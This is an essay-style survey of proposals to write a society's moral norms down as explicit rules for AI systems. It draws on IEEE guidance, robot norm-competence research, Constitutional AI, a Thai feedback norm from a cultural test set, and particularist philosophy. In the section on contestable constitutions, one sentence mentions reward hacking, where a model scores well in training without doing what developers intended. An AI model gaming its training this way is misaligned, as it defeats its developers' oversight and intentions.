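# Writing a culture's moral norms down as rules for AI systems

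## What it means to give an AI system a culture's norms as rules

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems behave as people want them to. It requires a standard of good behaviour, and one proposal is to take that standard from the society a system serves. People would write down the society's moral norms, standardise them, and give them to the system as explicit rules. The resulting set of norms, meant to represent one society or community, is called a code, and producing it is called codification. A system could use the code to report how people in that society judge an act, or to advise someone living there on what to do.

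Most experiments that bear on the proposal use language models, AI systems trained on text that answer in text, but the idea is older. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle said that a robot should learn what people would say a newborn child should learn, "the norms of its community". He expected robots to learn these norms much as children do, through observation and instruction. Codification replaces that long period of learning with a written text, so somebody has to decide what to include.

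### Norms and their neighbours

A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group hold one another to. Some norms forbid theft or breaking promises, while others govern how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk (*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). People enforce norms through social pressure, from gossip and open criticism to violence, even when no one has written them down.

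A moral norm is a norm whose breach people judge wrong, and not merely unusual, impolite or illegal. Thailand, the setting of the example below, has examples of the other three. According to Scroope's *Thai Culture*, a country profile for Australian readers, people from Bangkok tend to speak louder and faster than other Thais. This is a habit, and nobody requires a Bangkok resident to follow it. Thais beckon with the fingers pointing down, and pointing them up can be offensive. This is a convention, and a foreigner who gets it wrong is at most rude. Insulting the royal family is illegal. Scroope adds that it is also a social taboo, which makes it hard to tell whether some Thais defer out of respect or obedience.

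Researchers still disagree about how to sort norms into kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Anyone who compiles a moral code therefore has to decide which norms count as moral without settled guidance from the research.

Compilers also have to separate what people do from what they approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* points out that many norms persist although they are inefficient and even widely unpopular. A person who privately dislikes a norm may still follow it because everyone else seems to, and because she expects their disapproval if she stops. Her behavior won't reveal her dislike, so it is better to watch how people react when someone breaks the norm. In the Robohub article, Malle suggests that children learn this way which rules are strict and which are mere conveniences, because breaking a strict rule draws a more severe reaction.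 But reactions can also mislead. The Nation Thailand's *Understanding Kreng Jai* describes a Thai attitude of consideration and deference that may lead someone to smile and stay agreeable even when something is unfair, and an observer who took the smile for approval would record the wrong norm.

### Reporting a judgement and making one

A descriptive assessment states how a society judges an act, such as "People in Thailand disapprove of criticising a colleague openly." A prescriptive assessment states what someone ought to do, such as "You ought not to criticise your colleague openly." A good enough survey could show the descriptive statement to be false, but not the prescriptive one, because a person who accepts everything in the survey can still ask whether Thais are right about this, or whether a visitor has to go along with them. Getting from the first statement to the second takes a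 further premise that even a complete list of norms does not include, roughly that people ought to do what those around them approve of. Malle's remark about the norms of the community amounts to such a premise for robots.

AI systems easily blur the distinction between predicting moral judgements and making them, since both use much the same words. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a system named Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. They describe it as a model of descriptive ethical judgements, meaning that it predicts what people will think. Yet given the input "killing a bear", Delphi answered "It's wrong" without mentioning whose opinion this was, so a user could hardly tell whether the answer was a prediction or a verdict. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and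 colleagues (2021) were more guarded about the language model BERT, in which they had found a numerical measure that tracks people's views of right and wrong. They wrote that such models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong" and that nobody should use them to give actual advice.

### Culture and country

A culture is the shared norms and practices of a group, while a country is a political unit. Most studies use the country as a stand-in for the culture, largely because the data are organized by country. This works only if people within a country are fairly alike and people in different countries differ. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, checked both conditions by pooling 558 studies of cultural values. They found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries, which suggests that nationality is weak evidence of what a person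 values. The studies measured work-related values, mostly by questionnaire, so the figure may not carry over to moral norms.

Borders often have little to do with shared practices. Taras and colleagues give the case of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. Scroope writes that Thai government rhetoric in the late 1950s included the idea of a unified "Thai culture" and associated it with the Central Tai, the country's dominant ethnic group. The rhetoric persists alongside a recognition that people differ by region. A code for "Thailand" could thus reproduce a government's picture of the country, and its compilers might not notice.

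### From practice to rule in four steps

Someone first has to collect the norms from surveys, interviews or existing descriptions of the society. The next step is to standardise them by giving each norm a single wording and specifying whom it covers and in which situations. The norms are then encoded in a form that a system can use, and the system applies them to a case.

Norms can be encoded in different forms. A programmer might write a norm as a logical formula, such as "if x and y are colleagues, x does not directly criticise y". Malle describes norms as constraints on a robot's action planning, and a formula would suit that use. A database record stores the norm in labelled fields that a system can look up. The norm can also be included as text in a language model's prompt, the input the model processes before answering. Or it can go into a training document such as a constitution, which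 states in plain language the principles a developer trains a model to follow.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how a constitution is used in training under Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. In the first phase, a model answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle from the constitution, the original model revises the answer, and the developers train a new model on the revisions. In the second phase, the new model produces pairs of answers, a model acting as judge picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) shifts the new model towards the preferred kind of answer. After that, the principles need not appear in the prompt, but they are harder to amend than a line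 in a prompt or a database because changing one requires more training.

### The colleague's project plan

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) presents CultureLens, a set of 9,261 test records on 75 countries for studying how language models use cultural information. In one record, about Thailand, a colleague has just presented a project plan that contains several errors, and the question is how a person should give feedback. The recorded norm is "People generally avoid directly criticising others." The answer that fits the norm is to point out the errors indirectly, and the other answer is to point them out directly. Producing this record involved all four steps, and at each step a person or a model had to decide something that the norm leaves open.

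Arif and colleagues used a single source, the Cultural Atlas, an online collection of country profiles that includes Scroope's. They had a language model extract the norms from it, with instructions to keep what people expect, prefer, accept or discourage, and to leave out legal facts, statistics and behaviour that is merely common ("Divorce is uncommon" is one example of what to discard). These instructions screen out laws and habits, but they do not separate moral norms from etiquette. One of their sample norms, that adult children should care for elderly parents who need daily support, would surely belong in a moral code, but another, that diners should lift food with the fork's tines facing upward, would not.

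The norm about criticism falls somewhere between those two. The record links it to a value, avoiding harm or offence to others. Only 3,495 of the records have any equivalent. Scroope explains that pointing out people's errors can shame them and make them lose "face", meaning their reputation, dignity and honour. This sounds like a harm, which is a reason to call the norm moral. But a Thai office worker might equally well think a blunt colleague merely ill-mannered, and a compiler can't tell from the norm's wording whether it is about morality or manners.

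Standardising produced a sentence that contains the hedge "generally" but no conditions about rank or familiarity, although the instructions asked for such conditions wherever accuracy required them. Both seem to matter in Thailand. Scroope writes that bluntness is acceptable between people who know each other well, that Thais take more care with those of higher or unknown status, and that in business people expect those of higher status to open difficult conversations. So it matters whether the colleague with the faulty plan is an old friend, a junior or the head of the department, and the word "colleague" covers all of them. The hedge is also ambiguous, because "People generally avoid" literally describes what people do, and a reader has to infer that they also disapprove of those who do otherwise.

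Arif and colleagues encoded the norm as a record with separate fields and put parts of that record in the prompt. They chose to present the norm alone in some runs and with a sentence placing the scene in Thailand in others, and this difference affected the answers. Other encodings would have required other choices. In a logical formula, "generally" has to become something definite, such as a strict ban or a default with a list of exceptions. In a constitution, the norm would probably become a comparison, because the judging step compares answers. An Anthropic exercise that He and colleagues describe rewrote statements from the public in the form "Choose the response that is more X". But "choose the less directly critical response" sets no limit on how indirect the criticism can be. A judge applying it would pick the vaguer of two answers even if the colleague could no longer tell from it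 that the plan had errors.

Applying the norm to the case added the most assumptions. Silence also avoids direct criticism, so the norm leaves open whether to mention the errors at all, but both available answers assume that the person will. They rely on a second, unrecorded standard, that someone who sees mistakes in a colleague's plan should make them known. If no available act satisfies both the norm and this standard, the case is known in the literature as a norm conflict. "Indirectly" also needs interpreting, since it might mean a question in the meeting, a private word afterwards, or praise with a hint in it. He and colleagues make the same point about the rule "minimize harm", which a model could read as covering only physical harm or as including emotional and reputational harm, switching unpredictably between the two.

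The word "should" makes the question prescriptive, but the scoring is descriptive. Arif and colleagues instructed the models that graded free-form answers to check them against the documented norm, and not to consider whether that norm is universally true. This is a sensible way to run a test. But an assistant that treated a real question from an office in Bangkok the same way would be basing its advice on a description of the local norm, without stating the premise that the norm should be followed.

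Supporters and critics of codification disagree about how much a written code can settle and whether a society's approval is the right standard. The questions include whether one list can hold the norms of a society whose members differ, and whether giving an AI system a norm as a rule will make the system follow it. A code's writers also face the questions of what the system should do when two norms conflict, and who has the standing to decide what belongs in the code when the people it is meant to represent disagree.

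## The case for writing a culture's norms down

Some supporters of codification want to write down rules for one kind of robot in one kind of building, while others want a document for a whole country. Their arguments overlap because most of them concern what people can do with a norm once it is explicit, such as read it, object to it, or check whether a system follows it.

### The IEEE programme

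IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* sets out one detailed plan for the work. IEEE is a professional association of engineers that also publishes technical standards, but this document is a non-binding white paper. IEEE released the finished first edition in April 2019 after several years of consensus-building, as the engineering society NSPE reported in *IEEE Releases Ethics Guide in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Design* (2019).

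IEEE recommends that designers give a system norms instead of trying to give it values directly. Researchers find values hard to define, and it is difficult to imagine software that corresponds to "fairness" or "security". Norms are easier to work with because they show in people's behaviour and designers can write them as instructions to act in a certain way in a certain context. One of IEEE's examples is the norm against standing too close to people. A robot needs an actual distance to follow this norm, and researchers can measure what distance people in a given community consider too close. IEEE expects a system that follows a community's norms to act in line with the community's values too, since the norms probably reflect them.

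The programme has three stages. Designers identify the norms of the specific community the system will serve, implement those norms in the system, and evaluate whether the result conforms to them.

Identifying a community's moral norms takes research. Laws are easy to find because governments publish them, but people express moral norms through behaviour, language and custom. IEEE wants researchers to use several disciplines and methods to establish these norms. It considers it unrealistic to use a single set of norms for all systems in all contexts, and it also advises against tailoring a system entirely to one user. Researchers should study the community where the system will work, which might be as small as a nursing home, and focus on the norms relevant to the system's task. A self-driving car and a care robot in the same town would need different lists. The norms have to represent vulnerable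 and underrepresented groups as well as the dominant one, and human rights limit what the list may contain. Within those limits, the system can accommodate individual wishes. A patient could choose how often a care robot checks on her, but she could not have it use derogatory language about other social groups, because that would break a norm of the larger community.

To implement the norms, engineers connect them to the part of the system that chooses actions. IEEE leaves the method open. A "top-down" system checks its plans against explicit rules, while a "bottom-up" system learns from experience which behaviour is acceptable. Engineers can also combine the two, for example by having a separate rule-based component, which IEEE calls a gateway, check what a learned component proposes before the system acts. IEEE suggests that designers choose some norms that the system must never violate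 and have the gateway watch for breaches. If the gateway detects one, it should disable the system or restrict what the system can do. The gateway should not change its own settings while running, so that its rules stay as the designers left them. Designers also need records that let an inspector trace each norm from the original research to the finished system.

Evaluation starts before full deployment, when people from every demographic group in the community try out the system in a safe setting. It continues for as long as the system is in use. Evaluators first have to specify what following each norm would look like. They can't simply copy the standards people apply to one another, because people may expect a robot worker, but not a human one, to work without regular breaks. Evaluators also have to look for bias, because a system can apply a fair norm unfairly. For example, a robot that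 obeys spoken requests will serve women worse than men if its speech recognition is less accurate for female voices.

IEEE recommends that designers keep repeating these stages, because the first round of research will miss some norms and because norms change. However, it does not report on any system that has been through all of the stages. A later standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), belongs to a family of standards that IEEE traces back to *Ethically Aligned Design*. It sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during design, but gives no specific guidance on algorithms for applying values such as fairness.

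### A system of norms that context activates

IEEE draws on research by Malle and by Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University. In a 2014 interview with Brown University about a joint project, Malle said that besides doing the right thing, a morally competent person needs, among other things, to know the community's system of norms and be able to guide their behaviour by them. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed that this system has a structure, that people learn it flexibly and keep updating it, and that context determines which norms are active at a given moment.

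Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, which enough people in the community follow and demand of one another. Seeing a library is enough to activate the norm "be quiet". When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people mentioned applied to only one of the scenes. This was early research, and the figure must depend on how finely one distinguishes norms. "Be quiet" in a library and "keep your voice down" on a hospital ward could count as one norm or two. But if the figure is even roughly right, a code has to grow almost in proportion to the number of settings it covers.

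Malle and colleagues also describe how a robot might store a norm as 𝔻(A, C), where A is the action, C is the context and 𝔻 is a number from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means the community prohibits the action, 0.5 means the action is optional, and 1 means the community requires it. An interval around the number can represent how widely people comply. In a care home, A might be knocking and C entering a resident's bedroom. If everyone there insists on knocking, the value is close to 1, and if nearly everyone also does it, the interval is narrow.

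When the robot plans, required actions become goals, and those with higher values get higher priority. The robot abandons a goal if pursuing it would involve a forbidden action. Comparing every possible action with every norm could take far too much computation, so the robot has to identify its context and consult mainly the norms for that context. Ribino and Lodato describe a robot that does something similar on a small scale, adding actions to its plan or deleting them according to the social norms for the situation.

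Malle and Scheutz want robots to represent norms in this way for several reasons. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, they argue that people judge behaviour against norms, so a robot without them lacks the standard by which others will judge it. They add that a robot needs a moral vocabulary to represent norms and communicate about them. Malle's Robohub article adds that norms make people predictable, so a robot that knows them can better anticipate what people around it will do. *Learning How to Behave*, also by Malle and Scheutz, connects moral competence with safety, acceptance and justified trust.

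These reasons support giving a robot explicit norms, but not all of them require a written code, because a robot could also learn its norms, as Malle expects. Malle and colleagues note that few norms appear on signs and that spoken instructions may be rarer still. Someone compiling a code will therefore have to ask people what their norms are, because they can't copy them from what people already say and write. Later work from the same group puts less emphasis on finished rules. In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) suggest that people and robots may have to negotiate norms that are incompletely specified.

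### Reading and contesting a norm

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) compares a written constitution with the common practice of training a language model on people's choices between answers. A model trained on those choices picks up values that no one has stated, along with the biases of the people who chose. A constitution puts the values in writing, so that they can be "read, cited, and argued with".

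Beltoft and colleagues also want to trace each statement in a constitution to a source that justifies it. Suppose a care home's code for its robot contains the rule "wake residents by eight", and a resident's daughter objects. Her argument would depend on whether the rule came from the residents, the staff's shift plan or a doctor. If the robot had instead learned the practice from observation, she might not find out that there was a rule.

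But people can only contest what they understand, and the Thai norm about criticising colleagues showed how much a clear sentence can leave open. A readable code also doesn't show that the model follows it. Beltoft and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that developers can align a model with a document, and they acknowledge problems such as reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing what the developers wanted. People can therefore read and contest only the developer's stated intention. That is still useful, since they can object before anyone installs the system and hold the developer to the text afterwards.

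### Giving the norm as a reason

IEEE wants a system to explain its decisions on request, at the level of ordinary human reasoning and without incomprehensible technical detail. A system can do this well by citing a norm, as a human care worker might: "I knocked because people here knock before they enter a bedroom." Fisher, List and colleagues, in *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 research seminar, point out that a system that has learned its morality from large amounts of data may be unable to explain why its actions are moral.

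Such an explanation is only informative if the norm the system cites is the one that led to the action. Engineers can check this in a rule-based robot, because the program can log each rule it applies. The seminar participants wanted some systems, such as driverless cars, to carry an "ethical black box" that records moral decisions for accident investigators. The check is much harder with a language model. The model generates its explanation as it generates any other text, so it could cite a norm from the code that had no influence on its answer. A code would make such explanations easier to understand but not more reliable.

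Citing the norm also doesn't explain why anyone should follow it. Fisher and colleagues distinguish how to act from why, and note that competing moral theories can agree on how to act. A code that lists norms without reasons covers only how to act. That may be enough for knocking on doors, but it is less likely to satisfy a family who disagree with the robot about their father's treatment.

### Correcting an error in one place

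If a care robot with explicit norms keeps waking residents who want to sleep, an engineer can find and amend the rule responsible, and every robot using the same code of norms will change too. Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, describe training as slow and error-prone, and note that developers may have to repeat it for each system. IEEE says that changes to a norm can include its wording, its weight relative to other norms and the numbers that make it precise. For the care robot, changing the waking hour might be enough. Beltoft and colleagues want constitutions divided into sections so that people can revise one part at a time.

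The advantage is smaller for a constitution, since amending it requires retraining the model. Norms can also depend on each other. A new rule against waking anyone before nine might make the robot fail to give a morning dose of medicine if whoever wrote the medicine rule assumed residents would be awake.

A bad amendment also spreads as easily as a good one. IEEE wants the people in charge of a system to consult users and community representatives before changing its norms, and it warns against letting a system learn new norms without public or expert review. Such review slows corrections, but the delay seems worthwhile where a single edit affects every robot. Someone also has to notice an error before it can be corrected. IEEE suggests that systems ask for guidance when they are too uncertain about which norms apply, and that they respond to feedback from people who see them break one.

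### Testing for compliance

A written norm gives testers something definite to test against. IEEE grades tests by strength, from weak ones that look at a sample of the system's behaviour to strong ones that cover everything it could do in a range of scenarios. If the norms are logical rules, engineers can sometimes use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system's decisions always meet a stated requirement. Fisher and colleagues count this as a clear advantage of explicit rules.

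Such a proof covers the robot's reasoning but not its perception. If the robot mistakes a bedroom for a corridor, it will go in without knocking, even though the proof is valid. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that artificial agents could not yet recognise the relations that define many contexts, such as who is doing what to whom and in which role. That assessment is seven years old, but a robot proven to follow its rules still has to identify the context correctly to behave as intended.

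For a language model that takes its norms as text, testers mostly have to rely on weaker tests. They can give the model scenarios, or have a "red team" try to provoke it into breaking a norm, and then generalise from the results. IEEE asks evaluators to state how strong their method was and to limit their confidence accordingly. A code helps by giving everyone the same standard in advance, although two testers could still disagree about whether an answer breaks a norm that people "generally" follow. Testers could do without a code by asking a panel of local people to judge the system's behaviour, but a different panel might judge it differently, and the developer would not know beforehand what standard it had to meet.

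### Replacing the developer's defaults

Beltoft and colleagues discuss "sovereign" models, open-source language models that belong to a particular country, using Denmark as their example. They argue that without a deliberate constitution such a model will at best end up with the norms of the large AI developers. Those companies design their models for use everywhere, with no particular country's laws or democratic traditions in mind. Fisher and colleagues had similarly worried that manufacturers might implicitly impose one culture's morality on another through their choice of which moral code to build in.

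This is a good argument against doing nothing, since a model will have some norms whether or not anybody chooses them. But how much a model's defaults differ from local norms has to be measured, and may vary by country and topic. A local code that reproduced a government's picture of the nation might suit some citizens less well than the developer's defaults.

The argument also supports using local norms more than it supports writing them down. Denmark could train a model on thousands of Danish people's judgements about particular cases, which might displace the developer's defaults without any written rules. To justify a written code, its supporters need the other arguments, about reading, explaining, correcting and testing. IEEE also doesn't think that local norms should always prevail. It accepts that a community may sometimes have to be persuaded to accept systems that put international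 law or humanitarian principles ahead of racist or sexist local practices.

### A care home or a whole society

The modest version of the proposal is that a partial code would be useful in a bounded setting. Malle defends it in the Robohub article, where he expects near-future robots to have specific roles and need far fewer norms than people do. An elder-care robot could learn how to behave in a senior home without learning much about how to act in a kindergarten, where it will never work. Malle and colleagues add that if a nursing-home robot will encounter only a limited number of contexts, its designers can give it a list of telltale signs for each, which helps it recognise them faster and more accurately. IEEE's similarly modest recommendation concentrates on the norms for a system's own tasks and roles.

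The arguments for codification are strongest in such a setting. There are few enough residents, relatives and staff to consult all of them about the code, testers can try out a good share of the situations that will come up, and a nurse can step in when the code doesn't settle what to do. But a small setting still has hard cases. Malle's article opens with a robot nurse whose cancer patient begs for more morphine when the supervising doctor is unavailable to approve it.

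The ambitious version of the case is that a code could represent a whole society's morality. Beltoft and colleagues come closest to this. They want a national constitution that reflects a society's changing norms and values, but they would have citizens keep revising it and would deliberately leave some matters open. IEEE suggests in passing that designers could represent the norms of communities "from family to town to country and beyond", but it goes on to recommend something much narrower. Malle is also more ambitious in places, writing that a robot with a suitable network of norms would know how to behave in any scenario it could recognise, although he is describing a robot that learns its norms. He also speculates that people know more norms than words in their native language, which suggests that a complete list would be very long. Fisher and colleagues observed that nobody had completely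 formalised common-sense morality, so a code of this scope would probably have to be written in ordinary language, with its vagueness.

A successful code for a care home would be weak evidence that a national one could work. The care robot works in one building, but a general-purpose language model might get questions about a wedding, a business dispute and a dying parent within an hour. If most norms belong to a single context, as the 95% figure suggests, the norms for weddings will help little with the other two. The compilers could write separate norms for a vast number of situations, or general principles that each cover many. General principles would keep the code short, but a principle such as "treat people fairly" is very close to the values that IEEE considered too hard to build into a system directly.

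## The case for examples and judgement over rules

Some philosophers think that no code could be adequate for a whole society, however much work went into it, because no set of rules can hold everything a competent member of a culture knows about how to act. Some AI researchers add that a system doesn't need the rules, since it could learn the same knowledge from examples or by watching people. These claims support each other, but either could be true without the other. Examples might also fail to convey that knowledge, or they might work well even if an adequate code were possible.

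### McDowell on what rules leave out

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) argues that a kind person's knowledge is a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which he compares to perception. Many people would assume instead that it consists of general principles from which the person deduces what to do. A carer might reason that one should comfort people who are upset, that this resident is upset, and that she should therefore comfort him. On this view, a moral code would supply the principle in every such argument, and anyone who could recognise the relevant facts could work out what to do.

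McDowell finds it implausible that an adult's moral outlook could be written down as a set of rules. However subtle the code, he writes, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The person who wrote the code need not have changed her mind, because the rules never fully captured what she thought. Suppose the upset resident is a retired headmaster who hates fuss. A carer who knows him sees that it is kindest to bring his tea and leave. The carer could add an exception to the rules for people who hate fuss, but the next such resident may have lost his sister that morning and want someone to stay.

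McDowell thinks a ranking of concerns would not help either, because nobody can draw one up in advance for every situation. He gives the example of someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Concern for the friend explains the choice, but on another evening a different concern might matter more, and a person with good judgement sees which fact about the situation should determine the choice.

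McDowell expects readers to object that judgement without a formula must be arbitrary, and he answers with an argument from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is doing the same as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted the instruction, so it could not have proved that something in his mind guaranteed the right continuation. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic people rely on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, so judgements of kindness can rely on one too.

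This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that morality has no adequate rules, since arithmetic depends on the same shared sense and still has rules. For the stronger conclusion, McDowell relies mainly on how implausible codification looks "to an unprejudiced eye" and on Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. He offers little to persuade a reader who thinks that a long enough list of exceptions would make the rules adequate.

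McDowell also objects to applying principles mechanically. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out, a principle can be a useful guide even if it takes judgement to apply. A robot that checks its plans against logical formulas applies them mechanically, so McDowell's argument counts against it. A language model given the same norm as text can interpret it more freely, which can make its decisions better or worse.

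The purpose of the code matters too. McDowell is describing a virtuous person, who gets things right, but a code for descriptive assessments only has to predict how people in a society would judge an act. If local people reject its answer in one case out of fifty, the compilers might accept that error rate for questions about table manners but not for questions about a patient's treatment.

### Dancy on reasons that depend on context

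Jonathan Dancy's criticism goes further, because he doubts that moral thinking needs principles at all, a position he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Particularists can accept that some moral principles exist, but they deny that sound moral judgement depends on having a suitable supply of them.

Dancy distinguishes absolute principles from contributory ones. An absolute principle against breaking promises means that breaking a promise is always wrong, whatever the reasons for it. A contributory principle means only that breaking a promise always counts against an act, and other considerations may outweigh it. Dancy thinks that a morality of several absolute principles can't make sense of cases with real moral reasons on both sides. If one principle forbids an act and another requires it, at least one must be false.

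W. D. Ross published the best-known theory with contributory principles in 1930. He listed "prima facie duties", such as keeping promises, being just and not causing harm. Each duty always counts for something, but a more important one can outweigh it. On this view a just act can be wrong, for instance if only an injustice could save Holland from flooding. Ross's approach would suit the compilers of a code, who could list the duties and leave the weighing to whoever applies them.

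Dancy thinks that even Ross makes morality too regular. He argues for a "holism of reasons", in which a consideration that favours an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or may count against it. He starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Reasons for action can vary in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but someone protesting against an intrusive law may have a reason to do the act because it is illegal.

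Dancy sees no grounds for thinking that moral reasons are more regular than other reasons. Ross held that having promised to do something is always some reason to do it. Dancy challenges this by asking what would follow if he promised not to keep his next three promises. He makes a similar point about virtues such as considerateness. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is hardly a reason to do it.

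### The defence of general principles

Defenders of principles can add conditions. They might say that a promise counts in favour of acting only if the promised act is not immoral and nobody extracted the promise by force. Dancy replies that there is no obvious point at which to stop adding conditions, and that the conditions differ in kind from the original reason. The absence of force allows the promise to be a reason, but is not itself a reason to keep it. Dancy calls this an enabling condition.

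The distinction matters more to a philosopher who wants to explain what makes an act right than to someone writing a code. A care robot that keeps its promises, except those someone forced it to make, will behave the same way whatever the philosopher calls the exception. Dancy's point about where to stop is a bigger problem for the code's writers, because each condition takes work and they can't tell when they have finished.

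Another defence concedes that most reasons vary with context but holds that a core of them do not. Ross distinguished basic duties from those that derive from them. In Dancy's example, the fact that his son expects him in London is sometimes a reason to go and sometimes not, but when it is a reason, a defender of Ross can trace it to a basic duty such as keeping promises. Roger Crisp proposes the virtues as the core instead. Dancy's torturer is a problem for this proposal, but some other candidates are harder to reject. It is difficult to think of a case in which the fact that an act makes an animal suffer would not count against it at all. Holism allows for such reasons, since it denies only that all reasons must count the same way in every case.

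According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers including Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge treat moral principles as true, law-like generalisations about moral properties. Such generalisations can mention context. For example, "A promise counts in favour of acting unless someone extracted it by force" is general, yet it implies that promises count in some cases and not in others. The variability that Dancy describes therefore rules out many simple principles, but not principles altogether.

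The encyclopedia also separates standards, which are principles that explain why acts are right, from guides, which are principles people can use to make decisions. In its stock market analogy, "buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is useless as advice, whereas an investor can act on "have a diversified portfolio." A moral code for an AI system has to be a guide. Even if Dancy is right that no principle explains why acts are right or wrong, a code could still lead a care robot to act well in most of the situations it meets.

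But Dancy also warns that people who rely on principles for guidance are prone to argue that because a feature mattered in one case it must matter in the next, when they can infer only that it might. Malle and colleagues' notation partly avoids this mistake by tying each norm to a context, so that a norm for bedrooms doesn't automatically apply to corridors. Within its context, though, the norm has a fixed value, and Dancy would expect exceptions there as well.

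Case-by-case judgement also has a weakness, which Dancy discusses as special pleading. Someone who wants to be excused from a plain duty can always find some difference between this act and the usual ones. An AI system that judges case by case will meet many people with a motive to look for one. A nephew who wants his aunt's bank details may explain at length why the circumstances are unusual. A flat rule against disclosing them would stop him, but it would also stop a nephew with a real emergency.

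### Hart on the edges of general words

Even people who agree on a norm have to write it down in general words, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that there are cases where it is unclear whether such words apply. The rule "Knock before entering a resident's bedroom" clearly applies to a closed door at night, but it is less clear whether it applies to a curtained-off bed in a shared room. Studying the word "bedroom" more closely won't settle the question.

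Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, quotes Hart's two reasons why people who regulate the future run into this trouble, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The staff who wrote the rule about knocking may not have thought of shared rooms. They may also never have decided whether they wanted to protect privacy or to avoid hitting someone behind the door. The robot should announce itself at the curtain only if they wanted to protect privacy.

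Hart's objection to codes is much more limited than McDowell's because it applies only to unclear cases. Hart thought that when rules and precedents don't settle a case, courts have to balance the competing interests in the circumstances. A care home could similarly ask a nurse to decide what a robot should do at a curtain. Hart's objection also isn't a reason to prefer examples, because a robot that had learned to knock from a thousand closed doors would still have to work out whether a curtain was similar enough.

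### When people accept queue-jumping

These arguments rest on philosophers' own examples. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, instead asked members of the public about the everyday rule that people in a queue should wait their turn. They recruited 407 people online and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one setting, either a delicatessen, a queue for a bathroom or airport security. In each of the 25 scenarios, somebody wanted to go to the front. One customer had dropped his soup spoon and needed another, one was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and one just wanted to order a sandwich.

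Participants said whether the person could skip the queue. They also rated how much better or worse off skipping it would leave various people, including the queue-jumper and the first and last people in line, and answered a question about what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Half gave their ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards, and Awad and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the verdicts.

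The share of people who said yes varied by degrees from one scenario to another, whereas nearly everyone would have said no every time if they had only been applying the rule "don't cut in line". Awad and colleagues also tried a more refined rule, that people may skip the queue if they aren't there for its main purpose, such as buying food at the delicatessen. Under this rule the man with the dropped spoon could skip the queue, but the man who wants a sandwich couldn't. It didn't account for the pattern of answers either. The verdicts correlated most strongly with the ratings of what would happen if everyone did the same.

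Awad and colleagues take the graded answers as a hint that people were not using a simple rule. But each grade is the proportion of a group who approved. If 60% of participants followed one strict rule and 40% followed another, a scenario that only the first rule allowed would get 60% approval, even though no participant had weighed competing considerations. The correlation could also have arisen because people who had already decided that the queue-jumper was in the wrong rated the consequences to match.

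The study makes it unlikely that one short rule could describe everyone's judgements about queues. It gives less support to the idea that no general principle could, because "what if everyone did this?" is itself a general test. A code that included this test alongside the rule might predict many of the exceptions. Awad and colleagues go some way in this direction with a formal model meant for machines. Its variables describe the scenario, such as the place and the reason for skipping the queue, and a person's evaluation of it, such as the effect on those waiting. Together these determine whether the person finds the act acceptable.

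They also expect both methods of building AI systems to mishandle some exceptions. A system with explicit rules will go wrong when a rule is too general for an unusual case, and one that learns from examples will go wrong when the exception looks very different from anything in its training data.

### Delphi and the judgements of a crowd

Delphi, the system that answered "It's wrong" to "killing a bear", was an early large-scale attempt to teach a machine moral judgement by example. Its creators first described it in 2021. The 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, gives two reasons for using examples. First, AI systems have difficulty applying abstract rules to real situations, where the rules may conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. Second, researchers have to make many moral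 choices themselves when they write the rules, and fewer when they collect other people's judgements.

In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed presenting many people with moral scenarios and looking for patterns in their judgements. He never did this, and Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as a way to do it on a large scale.

They drew the 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets and called the collection the Commonsense Norm Bank. Then they took a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on common-sense questions, and trained it further to give the crowd's answers. The model needed common sense because many moral judgements depend on how the world works. For example, judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what would happen.

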